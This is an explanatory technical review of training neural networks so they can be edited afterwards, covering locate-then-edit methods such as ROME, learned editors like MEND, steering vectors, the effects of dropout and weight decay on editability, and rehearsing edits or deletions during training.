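# Training neural networks so that they can be edited afterwards

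## What editing a trained network means and where it fails

Model editing means changing one fact, concept or capability in a neural network after its training has finished, without training it again from scratch. An edit might be needed because a prime minister resigns, a classifier keeps confusing two kinds of vehicle, or a developer wants to remove weapon-making instructions from a chatbot. Most methods start with a network produced by *standard training* (training for the task alone, without preparing for later edits) and then search for a way to change it. A smaller body of work designs the training and the later edit together, so that the edit can target a known part of the network.

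### Networks, and ways to change them

A neural network is a chain of *layers*. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies it by a grid of numbers called *weights*, usually applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes the result on. The weights stay the same for every input. *Activations* are the numbers each layer produces for a particular input, such as a photograph or a sentence. Most language models are transformers, which read text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and alternate two kinds of layer. Attention layers carry information between tokens, and feed-forward layers process each token separately.

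*Gradient descent* sets the weights. Developers pick a loss, a number that is high when the network's outputs are wrong. A computer works out which direction of change in each weight would lower the loss, then moves each weight a little that way. It repeats this many times over the training data. No step assigns a fact to a location. Developers design the process but, as Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), almost never understand the mechanisms it produces.

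An *edit* is a targeted change to such a network, and the *editor* is whatever turns a request into that change, which can be an algorithm, a second network or, more recently, a language-model agent with tools. The most permanent kind of edit rewrites weights. *Steering* alters activations instead of weights while the network runs, usually by adding a fixed vector meant to represent a concept. *Ablation* switches a part of the network off or sets its output to zero. In systems that keep facts in a separate store, an editor can also rewrite a memory entry, which later computation then reads. These kinds of edit can overlap. For example, *Steer2Edit* (2026) starts from a steering vector and converts it by formula into small weight changes across many components.

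An edit can change a fact, for example by moving the Space Needle from Seattle to Paris, or it can change a concept. In *Editing a Classifier by Rewriting Its Prediction Rules* (2021), Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues changed how an image classifier handles snowy roads, so that it processes them as it would ordinary ones. They used a single photograph of a police van, with snow texture pasted over the road, and accuracy on snowy scenes rose for several other kinds of vehicle as well. But on 246 ordinary test pictures that contain snow, accuracy fell from 92.27% to 91.05%, a difference of three pictures.

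A capability, such as the ability to help someone build a biological weapon, draws on many facts and skills at once. Developers mostly want to remove a capability like this one, and researchers call that task unlearning. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* treats deleting a capability or a piece of knowledge as easier than changing it into something else.

### Locate-then-edit

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) presented ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), the best-known way to rewrite a fact.

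They first had to find the fact in the network. They ran GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, three times on each test sentence. The first run was unaltered. In the second, they added random noise to the tokens of the subject ("Space Needle"), which tends to make the model's answer wrong. The third run kept the noise but restored one activation from the first run. If that alone brings back the answer "Seattle", the activation matters for the fact. Over 1,000 facts, the noise cut the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single activation in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of this recovery was traced to the feed-forward layers in the middle of the network.

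Meng and colleagues then treated one weight matrix W in such a layer as a lookup table. An activation k goes in (the key, here "Space Needle") and an activation v = Wk comes out, carrying what the network associates with that subject. The edit has three steps:

1. Find k. Run the network on about fifty short random texts that end in "Space Needle" and average the activations that enter W.
2. Find the target v\*. Keep all weights fixed and use gradient descent on the output vector itself, until the network answers "Paris" when it receives that vector at that spot. A second term in the loss holds completions of "Space Needle is a" steady, so that it remains a tower.
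3. Change W so that the new matrix sends k to v\*, while disturbing the other stored pairs as little as possible.

The third step has an exact solution:

W_new = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, with Λ = (v\* − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

Here C summarises the keys that ordinary text produces, and the editor estimates it from Wikipedia. For a different key k′, the edit changes the matrix's output by Λ multiplied by the number kᵀC⁻¹k′. Another subject is largely unaffected only if that number is close to zero, and standard training has no term that pushes it towards zero. Later methods edit thousands of facts at once by accepting an approximate fit, (W + change)k ≈ v\*, across all of them.

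On CounterFact, a test set of false statements, ROME made the new answer more probable than the old one in 100% of cases, and in 96.4% when the prompt was reworded. For neighbouring subjects that should have kept the old answer, that answer was still more probable in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before the edit. These tests are easy to pass because the new answer only has to be more probable than the old one, even if the network would write something else. ROME also edits one fact at a time and in one direction, so changing the city given for a landmark doesn't cover prompts that start from the city, such as "The iconic landmark in Seattle is", which need a separate edit.

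### Learned editors

A year earlier, in *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021) had trained a second, much smaller network, MEND, to do the editing. MEND starts from the gradient that ordinary fine-tuning (further training on new examples) would use for a single correction, and transforms it into a better weight change. For a d-by-d weight matrix the gradient has d² entries, far too many to process directly, but the gradient for a single example is the product of two vectors of length d, so MEND only has to transform 2d numbers. To train MEND, they sample a practice edit, apply it, and penalise a wrong answer to a rewording of the edited question and any shift in the output on a random unrelated input. On GPT-Neo, with 2.7 billion weights, MEND's edits succeeded 81% of the time, against 55% for plain fine-tuning, but on an 11-billion-weight T5 the rates were 89%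 and 87%. When MEND made 125 edits at once on a smaller model, its success rate dropped to 67%. MEND leaves the network unchanged until it makes an edit, unlike the earlier Editable Neural Networks, which retrains the network to accept edits.

### What counts as a good edit

| Measure | What it records | Example: the Space Needle moves to Paris |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Share of requested changes that appear in the outputs | "The Space Needle is in" continues with "Paris" |
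| Generality | Whether the change also holds for rewordings and new examples | "Where would a tourist find the Space Needle?" gets the same answer |
| Side effects | Changes to outputs that the edit should have left alone | Other Seattle landmarks move to Paris too |
| Propagation | Whether conclusions that depend on the fact change with it | The country becomes France |
| Relearning test | Whether a short fine-tuning run brings back a removed capability | Applies to removals: if the capability returns quickly, the edit had only hidden it |

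An edit with few side effects is *local*. Researchers often call success "reliability" or "efficacy" and propagation "portability". *Editability* describes how well a particular network responds to a particular editor on these measures, and what resources the edit requires. Two classifiers with the same accuracy can differ in editability, and a network can be easy to edit with one editor and hard to edit with another.

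### Where weight editing stands in 2026

ROME and MEND are dated, but newer methods still build on them. *Capacity Allocation at the Source* (2026) describes locate-then-edit as a major paradigm. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applies it to a language model that is not a transformer, and *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies it to models that generate text by filling in blanks. Facts are stored in similar places in these diffusion models, but edits fail more often as the new answer gets longer, unless the optimisation of the edit also includes half-filled answers. *MetaKE* (2026) tries to close the gap between choosing v\* and changing W. Among learned editors, *EMSEdit* (2025) builds on MEND, and *Reinforcement Learning for Neural Model Editing* (2026) examines whether an agent can learn to edit from reward alone.

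Editors now get worse test results, mainly because the tests have improved. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested nine recent editors. One edit changed the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English. The edited models answered "English" as intended, but they gave the same answer to the prompt "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". The performance of all nine editors collapsed on such negations across four datasets, and it was markedly worse when the models were asked whether the new statement was true or false. Even an edit built from the sentence "is not English" left the model answering "English". This is probably because the editing recipe ties the subject's last token to the target word and takes little account of the words in between.

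Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) made edits one after another in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, let the edited models write freely, and had another model judge the meaning of what they wrote. ROME and MEND fell to near zero on every measure. AlphaEdit, a newer locate-then-edit method that tries to confine its changes to directions that existing keys do not use, did better on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It scored 69.49 for success and 55.50 for generality, but 8.38 for locality and 8.58 for propagation.

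The locality figure has to be compared with the unedited network's score. In the matching experiment on a reasoning model, that score was only 15.5, so AlphaEdit's 8.0 was a loss of about half, not 92%. The weak propagation result is harder to excuse. On the same model, propagation scored 4.4 before any edit, 7.6 with AlphaEdit, and 45.3 with a simple baseline that retrieves the new fact as text and leaves the weights unchanged. However, retrieval slows down every answer, while a weight edit does not.

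Part of the collapse under repeated edits comes from how the successive updates are computed. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that AlphaEdit and MEMIT, a many-fact successor of ROME, break down within about 2,000 edits made one at a time, whereas solving for 10,000 edits jointly does no such damage. The paper derives a one-at-a-time update that gives the same weights as the joint solution, at least when edits touch a single layer. After 10,000 CounterFact edits made this way, Qwen3-8B still gave the new answer for 91.3% of them, and its general language scores barely changed. But the edits were neither general nor local on this benchmark, with generality at 49.0% and locality at 8.8%. Locality was already down to 11.3% after the first thousand edits.

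### Entanglement

The negation failure comes from what the editor optimises, but side effects have more to do with the network. Many concepts share the same parameters, which is called *entanglement*, so a change made for one concept also affects the others. At the level of single neurons, *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) lists superposition, in which one neuron encodes several unrelated concepts, among the main obstacles to understanding networks. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* raises the possibility that knowledge and capabilities belong to large overlapping mechanisms, which would leave no separate component for an editor to find. Edits also interfere with each other, so *Capacity Allocation at the Source* thins out the target changes to reduce their overlap.

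Ren and colleagues propose a geometric explanation for why small changes do so much harm. A layer's activations vary much more along some directions than others. In the layers they measured in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the strongest direction was over a million times stronger than the weakest. If an edit shifts activations by c along a direction with singular value σ (the direction's overall strength across n sample inputs), the shift relative to that direction's normal size is √n·|c|/σ. A shift that is negligible along a strong direction can therefore be overwhelming along a weak one. When they compared relative shift with edit success, the rank correlation was −0.86 for ROME and −0.96 for MEMIT, but a statistically insignificant −0.20 for AlphaEdit. They call their theory a falsifiable hypothesis, which seems about right, since it fits the two older editors well and the newer one poorly.

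Entanglement can also make removal incomplete. If a dangerous capability depends on parameters that harmless tasks also need, an edit that preserves those tasks will leave much of the capability's mechanism in place. Current fine-tuning seems to have this problem. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* cites studies in which fine-tuning made mostly shallow changes to existing mechanisms and masked capabilities that simple changes to the model then restored. A network can therefore fail every question on a removed topic and still relearn the topic after a little fine-tuning, which is why the relearning test is needed.

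### Training with the editor in mind

Locate-then-edit and MEND both accept the network's arrangement of concepts as they find it. Co-design makes that arrangement part of the training problem. Write θ for the network's weights, r for an edit request, and E(θ, r) for the network after the editor has acted on it. Standard training looks for a θ with a low task loss. Co-design looks for a θ that makes this sum low:

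L_task(θ) + average over r of [ a·L_success(E(θ, r)) + b·L_side(θ, E(θ, r)) ]

L_success is high when the edited network fails to give the requested output, whether on the request itself, on rewordings or on new examples. L_side is high when the edited network behaves differently from the original on everything else. The constants a and b set how much task performance the developer will give up to reduce each term. MEND uses the same two editing terms to fit the editor to the network, whereas co-design trains the network to suit the editor. When the edit is meant to remove a capability, E must include some fine-tuning after the edit, because otherwise hiding the capability scores as well as removing it.

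Ropinski and Kranz (2026), in *Training Vision Models for LLM-Driven Weight-Space Programming*, train image classifiers on almost exactly this sum, and say that few works target editability during training. Other researchers don't write down a loss for editability. They give the network a removable module, or a memory with one entry per fact, which makes certain edits easy by construction. The sum can then be used to judge the resulting network.

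Developers still have to decide what to prepare, whether the weights of the last layer, a direction in the activations, a block of neurons to switch off, or a memory entry. That choice depends on the editor, because the formula includes E, and a network that responds well to a small algebraic change in one layer may be no easier to steer than before. The average over r also requires practice requests, which need labels for the concept each image shows, the documents that concern a hazardous topic, or the fact each sentence states. Developers can label only what they think of at training time, so much depends on whether the preparation also works for concepts that nobody labelled.

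## How ordinary training choices change later edits

Developers choose a network's regularisation, training length and data to make it accurate, usually without considering later edits, but these choices can also change editability. The cleanest test is to train the same network twice with one setting changed, then run the same editor on both copies. Researchers have done this for dropout, but the evidence on most other choices is weaker. Some researchers varied the training but never ran an editor. Others ran an editor on finished networks and looked for properties that correlate with successful edits, which can't show how changing the training would affect editing.

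### Dropout

At each training step, dropout randomly sets activations to zero, each with a fixed probability such as 10%. The network can't rely on any single activation, so it tends to spread information across several. Developers turn dropout off after training. The technique dates from a time when networks trained on the same examples many times and could memorise them. Language models often train on their pretraining text (the large general corpus they learn from first) only once, so memorisation is less of a worry.

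In a controlled comparison from 2025, researchers pretrained language models for a single pass through the data with varying amounts of dropout. They used BERT, which fills in missing words, and two sizes of Pythia (160 million and 1.4 billion weights), which predicts the next token. The models without dropout did better at language modelling, grammar, question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Using dropout only early in training was also worse than not using it at all.

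The researchers then edited the models with two methods. MEND is a learned editor that turns the gradient from a single correction into a weight change, while ReFT (representation fine-tuning) leaves the weights alone and learns a small change to the activations. MEND succeeded more often on the models trained without dropout, and ReFT worked equally well on both kinds of model.

This difference may arise because dropout spreads a fact over many partly redundant weights, so a weight change computed from one example could easily miss some of them. ReFT acts on the activations that those weights jointly produce, so it would depend less on how the fact is distributed among them. This explanation is a guess, but leaving out dropout improved the models and also made them easier for MEND to edit, so there was no trade-off here. The comparison covers only small models and two editors, so the gap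 might not carry over to much larger networks or to locate-then-edit methods such as ROME. Regularisation is not always bad for editing, and label smoothing, which trains a network towards slightly softened answers, has been used deliberately to prepare networks for edits.

### Weight decay

Weight decay pulls every weight towards zero throughout training. In AdamW, the usual training algorithm for language models, each step first moves the weights from θ to θ′ according to the gradient, and then shrinks them:

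θ_new = θ′ − γλθ

Here γ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps, and λ is the strength of the weight decay. With γ = 0.001 and λ = 0.1, weight decay shrinks each weight by 0.01% at each step. Weights therefore move towards zero unless the gradient keeps pushing them away from it.

Most developers set the weight decay coefficient, λ, to 0.1. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) tested whether that is the best value for a model that will be trained further. They pretrained Llama-2 and OLMo-2 models with 0.5 to 4 billion weights, changing only λ, and fine-tuned each on twelve tasks, including mathematical and medical reasoning. On the reasoning tasks, the best value was 1.0 for models pretrained on 20 tokens per weight and 0.3 for a model pretrained on 140.

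The best model before fine-tuning wasn't always the best afterwards. In the longer training run, a decay setting of λ = 0.1 gave the lowest loss on unseen text, at 2.609, compared with 2.621 for 0.3 and 2.706 for 1.0. But both models with stronger decay did better than it after fine-tuning. The advantage of stronger decay held when Han and colleagues varied the learning rate and the fine-tuning settings.

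This controlled comparison is only indirect evidence about edits. Han and colleagues fine-tuned models on whole datasets and measured how well the models learned the new tasks, but they didn't test targeted edits. Stronger decay could even make targeted edits worse, because a network that learns new material easily might also show more side effects from each edit, or lose earlier edits faster during later fine-tuning.

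### How long the network has trained

Steering can fail on a partly trained network but work on the same network after more training. She, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?*, tracked this in Crystal, a language model with 7 billion weights whose developers released checkpoints (copies saved during pretraining). They first fine-tuned each checkpoint briefly on dialogue, because the raw checkpoints gave meaningless replies.

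To find a direction for anger, they wrote pairs of short scenarios, one that would make a person angry and one that would evoke another emotion. They recorded the activations at the last token of each and subtracted one from the other. They used the direction along which these differences varied most as the steering vector, adding it to the top ten layers at a fixed strength. ChatGPT then rated how angry the replies sounded.

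Steering towards anger had no notable effect until about 68% of the way through pretraining, and then its effect rose sharply. Fear also became steerable fairly early. Sadness, surprise and disgust responded later and more weakly, and their results were still inconclusive at the end of training. Checkpoints could write angrily when prompted well before the anger vector worked, so the ability to express an emotion isn't enough to make it steerable.

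She and her colleagues found similar differences when they steered towards correct answers on four question-answering tests. Steering lowered accuracy on early checkpoints. It began to help about 65% of the way through pretraining on OpenBookQA, a test of elementary science facts, and at 90% on RACE, a reading test. On the two ARC science tests, it did not help until 98% and 99%.

All the checkpoints come from one training run, so differences in architecture can't explain the result. But the learning rate and the amount of text seen both change during the run, and the experiment can't separate their effects. The steering strength may also distort the comparison. The best strength was about 10 for Crystal and 3 for Amber, a second 7-billion-weight model, and She and colleagues didn't investigate why. If the best strength also shifts during training, using a fixed strength will make some checkpoints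 look less steerable than they are.

The paper's explanation for the late onset is that steering needs a concept to have a clear direction of its own. The evidence for this is a correlation. Before 48% of pretraining was complete, the anger direction was little better than noise, and after 68%, the score for how strongly activations align with it exceeded 0.8 in the higher layers. Many other properties of a network also develop over the same period, so something else could explain the late onset.

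### What the training data contain

With ordinary text, nobody knows exactly which facts a network was trained on, how often each appeared, or which other facts depend on them. In *Behemoth*, Iofinova and Alistarh (2026) avoided this problem by inventing all the data. Each fact links a subject, a relation and an object, as in "Mary works at Acme", but is made of artificial tokens that each have only one purpose. They trained Pythia models with 31 million weights from scratch on these facts, using enough subjects to nearly fill the model's capacity. They then edited the models with three methods: fine-tuning all weights, ROME, and LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that restricts the weight change to a limited number of directions (its rank).

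They built three datasets, which differ in how the facts relate to each other:

| Training data | Subjects learned | Accuracy | Does the linked fact change after a single edit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six independent facts per subject | 120,000 | 95% | There is no linked fact |
| Two of the six facts always match | 170,000 | 98% | Usually (90% of the time with ROME) |
| Each object has an attribute that the subject shares | 80,000 | 97% | Almost never |

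Single edits were easy when the facts were independent. LoRA of rank 32 made them while keeping the other facts accurate, and ROME failed about 5% of the time. Making ten different edits at once required LoRA of at least rank 64. Erasing a whole relation, by having the model give the same object for every subject, did much more damage, lowering accuracy on the other facts to 70–80%. This is surprising because the model could in principle have kept all its stored facts and learned one simple rule for its output.

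In the second dataset, two facts about each subject always had the same value, so a network could store them once. ROME changed the requested fact every time but the other only 90% of the time. Removal carried over less well. When Iofinova and Alistarh fine-tuned all the weights to forget the first fact, the model could still state the second almost perfectly, which revealed the value it was meant to forget. LoRA with a low rank removed more of the second fact.

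The third dataset tests propagation. The model learned the equivalents of "Mary works at Acme", "Acme is in Springfield" and "Mary lives in Springfield". With every editor tested, editing Mary's employer almost never changed her home.

The likely cause is how the model learned to store the facts during training. A model that worked out Mary's home from her employer would need to store only 2,400 extra object attributes, which take about 41,000 bits, compared with about 21 million bits for the independent facts. Yet the model could hold only two-thirds as many subjects as before, and accuracy on 120,000 subjects stayed below 90% even after training five times longer. The model seems to have memorised each person's home separately. In that case, an editor that changes only the employer can't update the home, however well the editor is designed.

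The experiment gives exact control over the data, but the three datasets differ in more than their links. For example, the matching facts have only two possible values, while most of the others have 400, so the contrast between 90% and almost zero can't be attributed to the type of link alone. A tiny model with an artificial vocabulary may also store facts differently from a large one trained on the same fact in many wordings.

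How often a fact appears in the training data probably matters too. Iofinova and Alistarh cite earlier work on synthetic data in which facts that appeared more often were harder to unlearn, and removing them damaged the model.

In models trained on real text, specific facts seem easier to change than general ones. *KnowledgeSmith* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to arrange facts from economics, physics, history and biology into hierarchies, from broad concepts down to particular instances. It edited facts at each level in 13 models with 1 to 123 billion weights, using AlphaEdit and between 1 and 10,000 training examples, and tested the results with four-option questions. Edits to the most specific facts could reach near-perfect accuracy with relatively few examples. Accuracy levelled off much lower for the most general facts, and somewhere in between for the intermediate ones.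 History facts were harder to change than those in the other subjects, and sometimes barely changed even with many examples.

Luo and colleagues attribute the lower ceiling to dependence, because a change to a general fact has to fit with every fact that depends on it. Frequency could also explain it, since general facts probably appear more often in training text. They can't distinguish between these explanations, because they compared different facts in finished models and never varied the training. "Near-perfect" is also not typical of their results. In a separate comparison on an 8-billion-weight Llama model, AlphaEdit with ten examples scored 25%, the same as random guessing on four-option questions, and LoRA scored 16.7%.

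Smaller models needed only a handful of examples to learn an edit, fewer than larger models did, but they lost more of their other knowledge.

### Why some behaviours resist steering

Emotions became steerable at different times in Crystal, and some behaviours still resist steering in fully trained models. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for the reason in 36 behaviours and personality traits of Llama 2-7B-Chat. For each behaviour, Braun paired questions x with an answer y⁺ that shows the behaviour and an answer y⁻ that doesn't. The steering vector s is the average difference between the activations a that the two answers produce in layer 13:

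s = average over pairs of [a(x, y⁺) − a(x, y⁻)]

Adding s should make the model favour the first kind of answer. It did on average, but it pushed the model the wrong way on about a third of the test questions. That share ranged from 3% to 50% across individual behaviours, and steering is useless at 50%.

Two properties of the activations predicted which behaviours would respond. One is directional agreement, which is how closely the differences from individual pairs point in the same direction as their average. When they point in many directions, the average represents none of them well. The other is how well the two kinds of answer separate along the steering direction. Braun projected all the activations onto that line and computed

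d′ = |mean⁺ − mean⁻| / √(½(variance⁺ + variance⁻))

which is the distance between the two groups relative to their spread. Behaviours with higher agreement or higher d′ had larger steering effects and fewer questions where steering backfired. These are correlations across 36 behaviours in one model.

Braun also ran a controlled test of whether better prompts could fix the weak behaviours. The test compared seven ways of collecting the activations, using different combinations of an instruction to show the behaviour, five worked examples, and an answer already filled in. The resulting vectors often pointed in different directions, with cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86 (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated directions). But no method was clearly better than the others, and they mostly succeeded and failed on the same behaviours.

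The prompts with instructions made the differences agree more closely. Without a filled-in answer, ten pairs produced nearly the same vector as 500, but steering worked no better. An editor can therefore raise directional agreement without improving steering. Agreement probably results from a well-organised representation, and changing the prompts raises agreement without making the representation better organised. Braun concludes that many behaviours don't correspond to a single direction in the network, and that no fixed vector will suit them.

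Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, reached a related conclusion about simple concepts, such as whether a country is in Europe or Asia. A transformer makes a prediction by multiplying its last activations by an output matrix, which gives every token a score. Billa applied the same matrix to the activations of earlier layers and recorded how often the correct token already scored highest. Computing this share, called A_lin, requires no training.

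The reason it should predict steering is simple. Let C(h) be the token scores that the output step gives for activations h. This step is roughly linear, so adding a steering vector d gives

C(h + d) ≈ C(h) + C(d)

Steering works if C(d) is high for the desired token. If the output matrix doesn't connect the vector's direction with that token, adding the vector does little or has unpredictable effects.

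Across 24 pairs of opposing concepts and five models, a concept's highest A_lin in any layer correlated with its largest steering effect at 0.86 to 0.91. This correlation is partly trivial, because steering hardly ever works on a concept with an A_lin near zero. Among concepts with an A_lin above 0.1, the correlation fell to about 0.5 on Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-2-2B but stayed between 0.84 and 0.93 on two Qwen models and Llama-8B. These last figures come from only 9 to 14 concepts per model. One exception was the odd-even number concept on Gemma, which had a moderate A_lin but barely responded to steering because its steering vector didn't point towards the word "odd".

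Billa distinguishes three cases. If even a small trained network can't recover the concept from the activations, the model doesn't yet represent it there, and no steering method should work. If the small network can recover the concept but A_lin is low, the concept is present in a form that can't be decoded directly with the output matrix, and a simple steering vector fails. If A_lin is high, a simple steering vector works.

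All three can occur in one model, at different layers. When Billa steered Gemma-2-2B from London towards Paris at layer 13, in the middle of the network, nothing changed. Steering at layer 22 made the model place Big Ben in "the heart of Paris, France". This controlled comparison shows that some apparent failures of steering come from choosing the wrong layer.

The results are less informative about which training choices would help. Across Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion weights, the number of concepts with an A_lin above 0.1 rose from 5 to 9 out of 23. Billa predicts from A_lin that these concepts are steerable, but the measured steering effect was no higher in the largest model (0.037) than in the 410-million-weight model (0.038). A_lin on Gemma-2-2B predicted the steering effect on Llama-8B with a correlation of 0.88, nearly as well as Llama's own A_lin did. Which concepts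 respond best therefore seems to depend largely on the concepts themselves, or on text that both models learned from, and less on the details of one training run.

Han and colleagues found that stronger weight decay makes representations more linearly separable, so that a simple classifier trained on the activations could more accurately tell positive from negative reviews, or sports news from business news. Billa's results suggest that this may not make the models easier to steer. A similar classifier that Billa trained on Gemma-2-2B was over 93% accurate at every layer, including early layers where steering had no effect. With thousands of activations to work with, a classifier can nearly always find some direction that separates two groups, whether or not the network's output depends on it. Steering the models that Han and colleagues trained would directly test whether stronger weight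 decay makes steering easier, since those models differ only in weight decay.

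## Rehearsing weight edits during training

Dropout and weight decay affect editability by accident. A developer who knows roughly how the network will be edited later can instead rehearse such edits during training, and adjust the weights until they work. Each rehearsal has four steps:

1. Simulate an edit. Pick a practice request, such as a new label for a few images, and compute the weights that the editor would produce.
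2. Measure how well the edited network makes the requested change, and how much its outputs have moved on everything else.
3. Send the error back through the edit. Work out which change to the original weights would have given a better edited network, and move them a little that way, together with the usual update for the task.
4. Discard the edited weights and carry on training from the original ones.

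Step 3 only works if the edit is a differentiable function of the original weights. Suppose the editor takes a single gradient step on an edit loss l, so that E(θ) = θ − α∇l(θ), and a second loss L scores the edited network. By the chain rule, the gradient of L(E(θ)) with respect to θ is

(I − αH) · ∇L(E(θ))

Here ∇L(E(θ)) is the ordinary gradient at the edited weights, I is the identity matrix, and H contains the second derivatives of l. The H term accounts for how the edit changes with the original weights. It takes a lot of computation, so some methods leave it out, which is called a first-order approximation. The loop comes from meta-learning, where researchers had used it to train networks that learn a new task in a few gradient steps. Researchers can also use it to rehearse changes to activations.

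### Editable Neural Networks

Sinitsin, Plokhotnyuk and colleagues (2020), in *Editable Neural Networks*, used the loop to prepare networks for corrections. Their editor is gradient descent on one example. It takes up to ten steps and stops once the network ranks the requested label first. With θ̂ for the edited weights, the training loss is

L_task(θ) + c_edit · max(0, l(θ̂)) + c_loc · KL(p_θ ‖ p_θ̂)

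The edit loss l is the gap in log-probability between the network's top label and the requested one, so it reaches zero when the edit succeeds. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how far the edit has moved the network's output probabilities on ordinary inputs. Training also optimizes the editor's step size.

They first tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Each edit changed the network to give one test image a randomly chosen label, and they measured how much the error rate on the whole test set changed. In a normally trained network, editing by plain gradient descent changed it by 3.8 percentage points on average. A better editor, which scales the step for each weight and changes only one block of layers, roughly halved that to 1.77 points with no change to the training. Rehearsal roughly halved it again, to 0.86 points, and the unedited network was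 as accurate as before (6.31% error, against 6.3%). A heavier penalty on side effects reduced the change further, to 0.65 points, but raised the unedited network's error to 7.19%. Rehearsal made training about 2.5 times slower.

Rehearsal can also start from a finished network, which avoids repeating a long training run. Sinitsin and colleagues fine-tuned a trained ResNet-18 (a small convolutional network) this way on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs. Rehearsal made almost no difference when they edited an existing block of layers. Those edits changed the error rate by 3.78 points, compared with 3.89 without rehearsal. When they added an extra layer and edited only that, the change was 0.57 points. It was 2.80 points for a control network with the same extra layer, trained to copy the original network's outputs without rehearsing any edits, so rehearsal accounts for about two-thirds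 of the improvement from 3.89 to 0.57.

The choice of practice requests mattered too. A more realistic test involved correcting the network's labels for 1,000 photographs that ImageNet classifiers nearly always get wrong. Each correction changed the error rate by 0.314 points if the network had practised with random labels. The change fell to 0.146 points with practice labels that the network ranked about as low as it usually ranks the true label of such a photograph. Practising on 6,500 similarly difficult photographs was no better, at 0.167 points. A developer therefore seems to need a rough idea of the mistakes to expect, but not examples of them.

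The method also worked on a German–English translation model. Each edit to the normally trained model lowered its BLEU score, a measure of overlap with human translations, by 0.76 points. With rehearsal and the same step size, the drop was 0.35 points. Before editing, the two models translated equally well.

Mitchell and colleagues considered this approach effective but too resource-intensive for very large models, so MEND trains only the editor. Much of the later work also leaves the network's training unchanged. For example, *MetaKE* simulates an edit and corrects it, but only to improve the target of that one edit.

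### Preparing for deletion requests

In *Ready2Unlearn*, Duan, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied the loop to data that a company may later have to delete from a model, for instance because a customer withdraws consent. The editor is gradient ascent, a common unlearning method that changes the weights to raise the loss on the unwanted data. They assume that the developer no longer has the rest of the training data by then, so nothing in the unlearning step itself protects the model's other abilities.

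Before training, the developer sorts the data into a revocable set F, such as customers' messages, and a stable set R, such as public reference works. A third set, C, resembles the revocable data in style. Each rehearsal takes one ascent step on revocable examples, θ̂ = θ + α∇L(θ; F), and training then lowers

−L(θ̂; F) + λ₁L(θ̂; R) + λ₂L(θ̂; C) + λ₃L(θ; all data)

The first term rewards fast forgetting, and the second protects performance on the stable data. The third is meant to make the ascent step remove what is distinctive about the revocable data, such as a password, without removing the general style of an email. The last is the ordinary task loss. Duan and colleagues used the first-order approximation to compute the gradients in the image experiments.

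They tested the method on handwritten digits and on images of tissue, treating each class in turn as the one to delete. When accuracy on that class had fallen to 50% in networks prepared with the method, it still averaged about 75% in the comparison networks. Some of the comparison networks had been prepared in simpler ways, such as by giving the revocable images half the usual weight or adding noise to them.

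Language models prepared this way also forgot book and news text in fewer steps than the alternatives. The models tested were two sizes of GPT-2 and two of Llama-3.2, with up to 3 billion weights. The formal comparison took place when the loss on the forgotten text reached 20. That is an odd point to measure forgetting, because a model with such a high loss has done more than forget the text. It gives the true text far less probability than it would by guessing uniformly among all tokens, which would produce a loss of about 11 or 12.

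The prepared networks kept more of their other abilities than unprepared ones, but they still lost a lot. In one experiment with digits, their accuracy on the digits they were supposed to keep fell by 17 to 23 percentage points, depending on λ₁, while their accuracy on the digit they were supposed to forget fell only from 94–99% to 54–68%.

To test whether forgotten material comes back, they unlearned some emails in the Enron corpus of company emails and then fine-tuned the models on others. For Llama-3.2-1B, the loss on the forgotten emails settled at 5.24 if training had included the third term and 4.69 if it hadn't. For GPT-2, it settled at 8.04 and 7.40. The gain is modest, and the test is fairly gentle. The formula scores the similar emails immediately after the ascent step and doesn't simulate the fine-tuning that follows. Preparation also appears to use the same set C that the test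 later fine-tunes on, so the prepared model may simply have less left to learn from those emails. Fine-tuning on a few of the forgotten emails themselves would be a harder relearning test.

Preparation added 13.7% to training time on average, and its benefit faded with further training. In a 20-epoch run, four epochs (passes through the data) of preparation worked best near the end, although even early preparation was better than none. Mistakes in sorting the data reduced the benefit but didn't remove it. Duan and colleagues expect the method to help only with unlearning by gradient ascent.

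### Edit-Ready Training

In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) used a language model as a new kind of editor. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra inspected and rewrote the weights of other networks without using gradients, which they call weight-space programming. By changing 0.016% of the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model, Astra raised its score on the mathematics test MATH-500 from 7.9% to 48.1%.

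A training loop can't send gradients through a language model's decisions about what to edit. Ropinski and Kranz solved this by imitating the edits with formulas. They first had Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 edit normally trained image classifiers. Over 90% of the time, it mainly changed the last layer, called the *head*. The head computes the class scores Wf(x) + b, where f(x) is a list of features, W is a weight matrix and b contains a constant for each class. Most of the edits altered only two rows of W, one for the class that images were being moved out of and one for the class they were being moved into. These edits were also concentrated on the few features that best distinguished those images from others.

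Edit-Ready Training rehearses edits of this form. Each rehearsal moves a concept, such as a bird species, from its source class y to a target class t. Four *support* images of the concept define the edit, and four other images of the same concept, the *query* images, test whether the edit generalizes. The edit should not change the network's predictions on *reference* images, which show other concepts.

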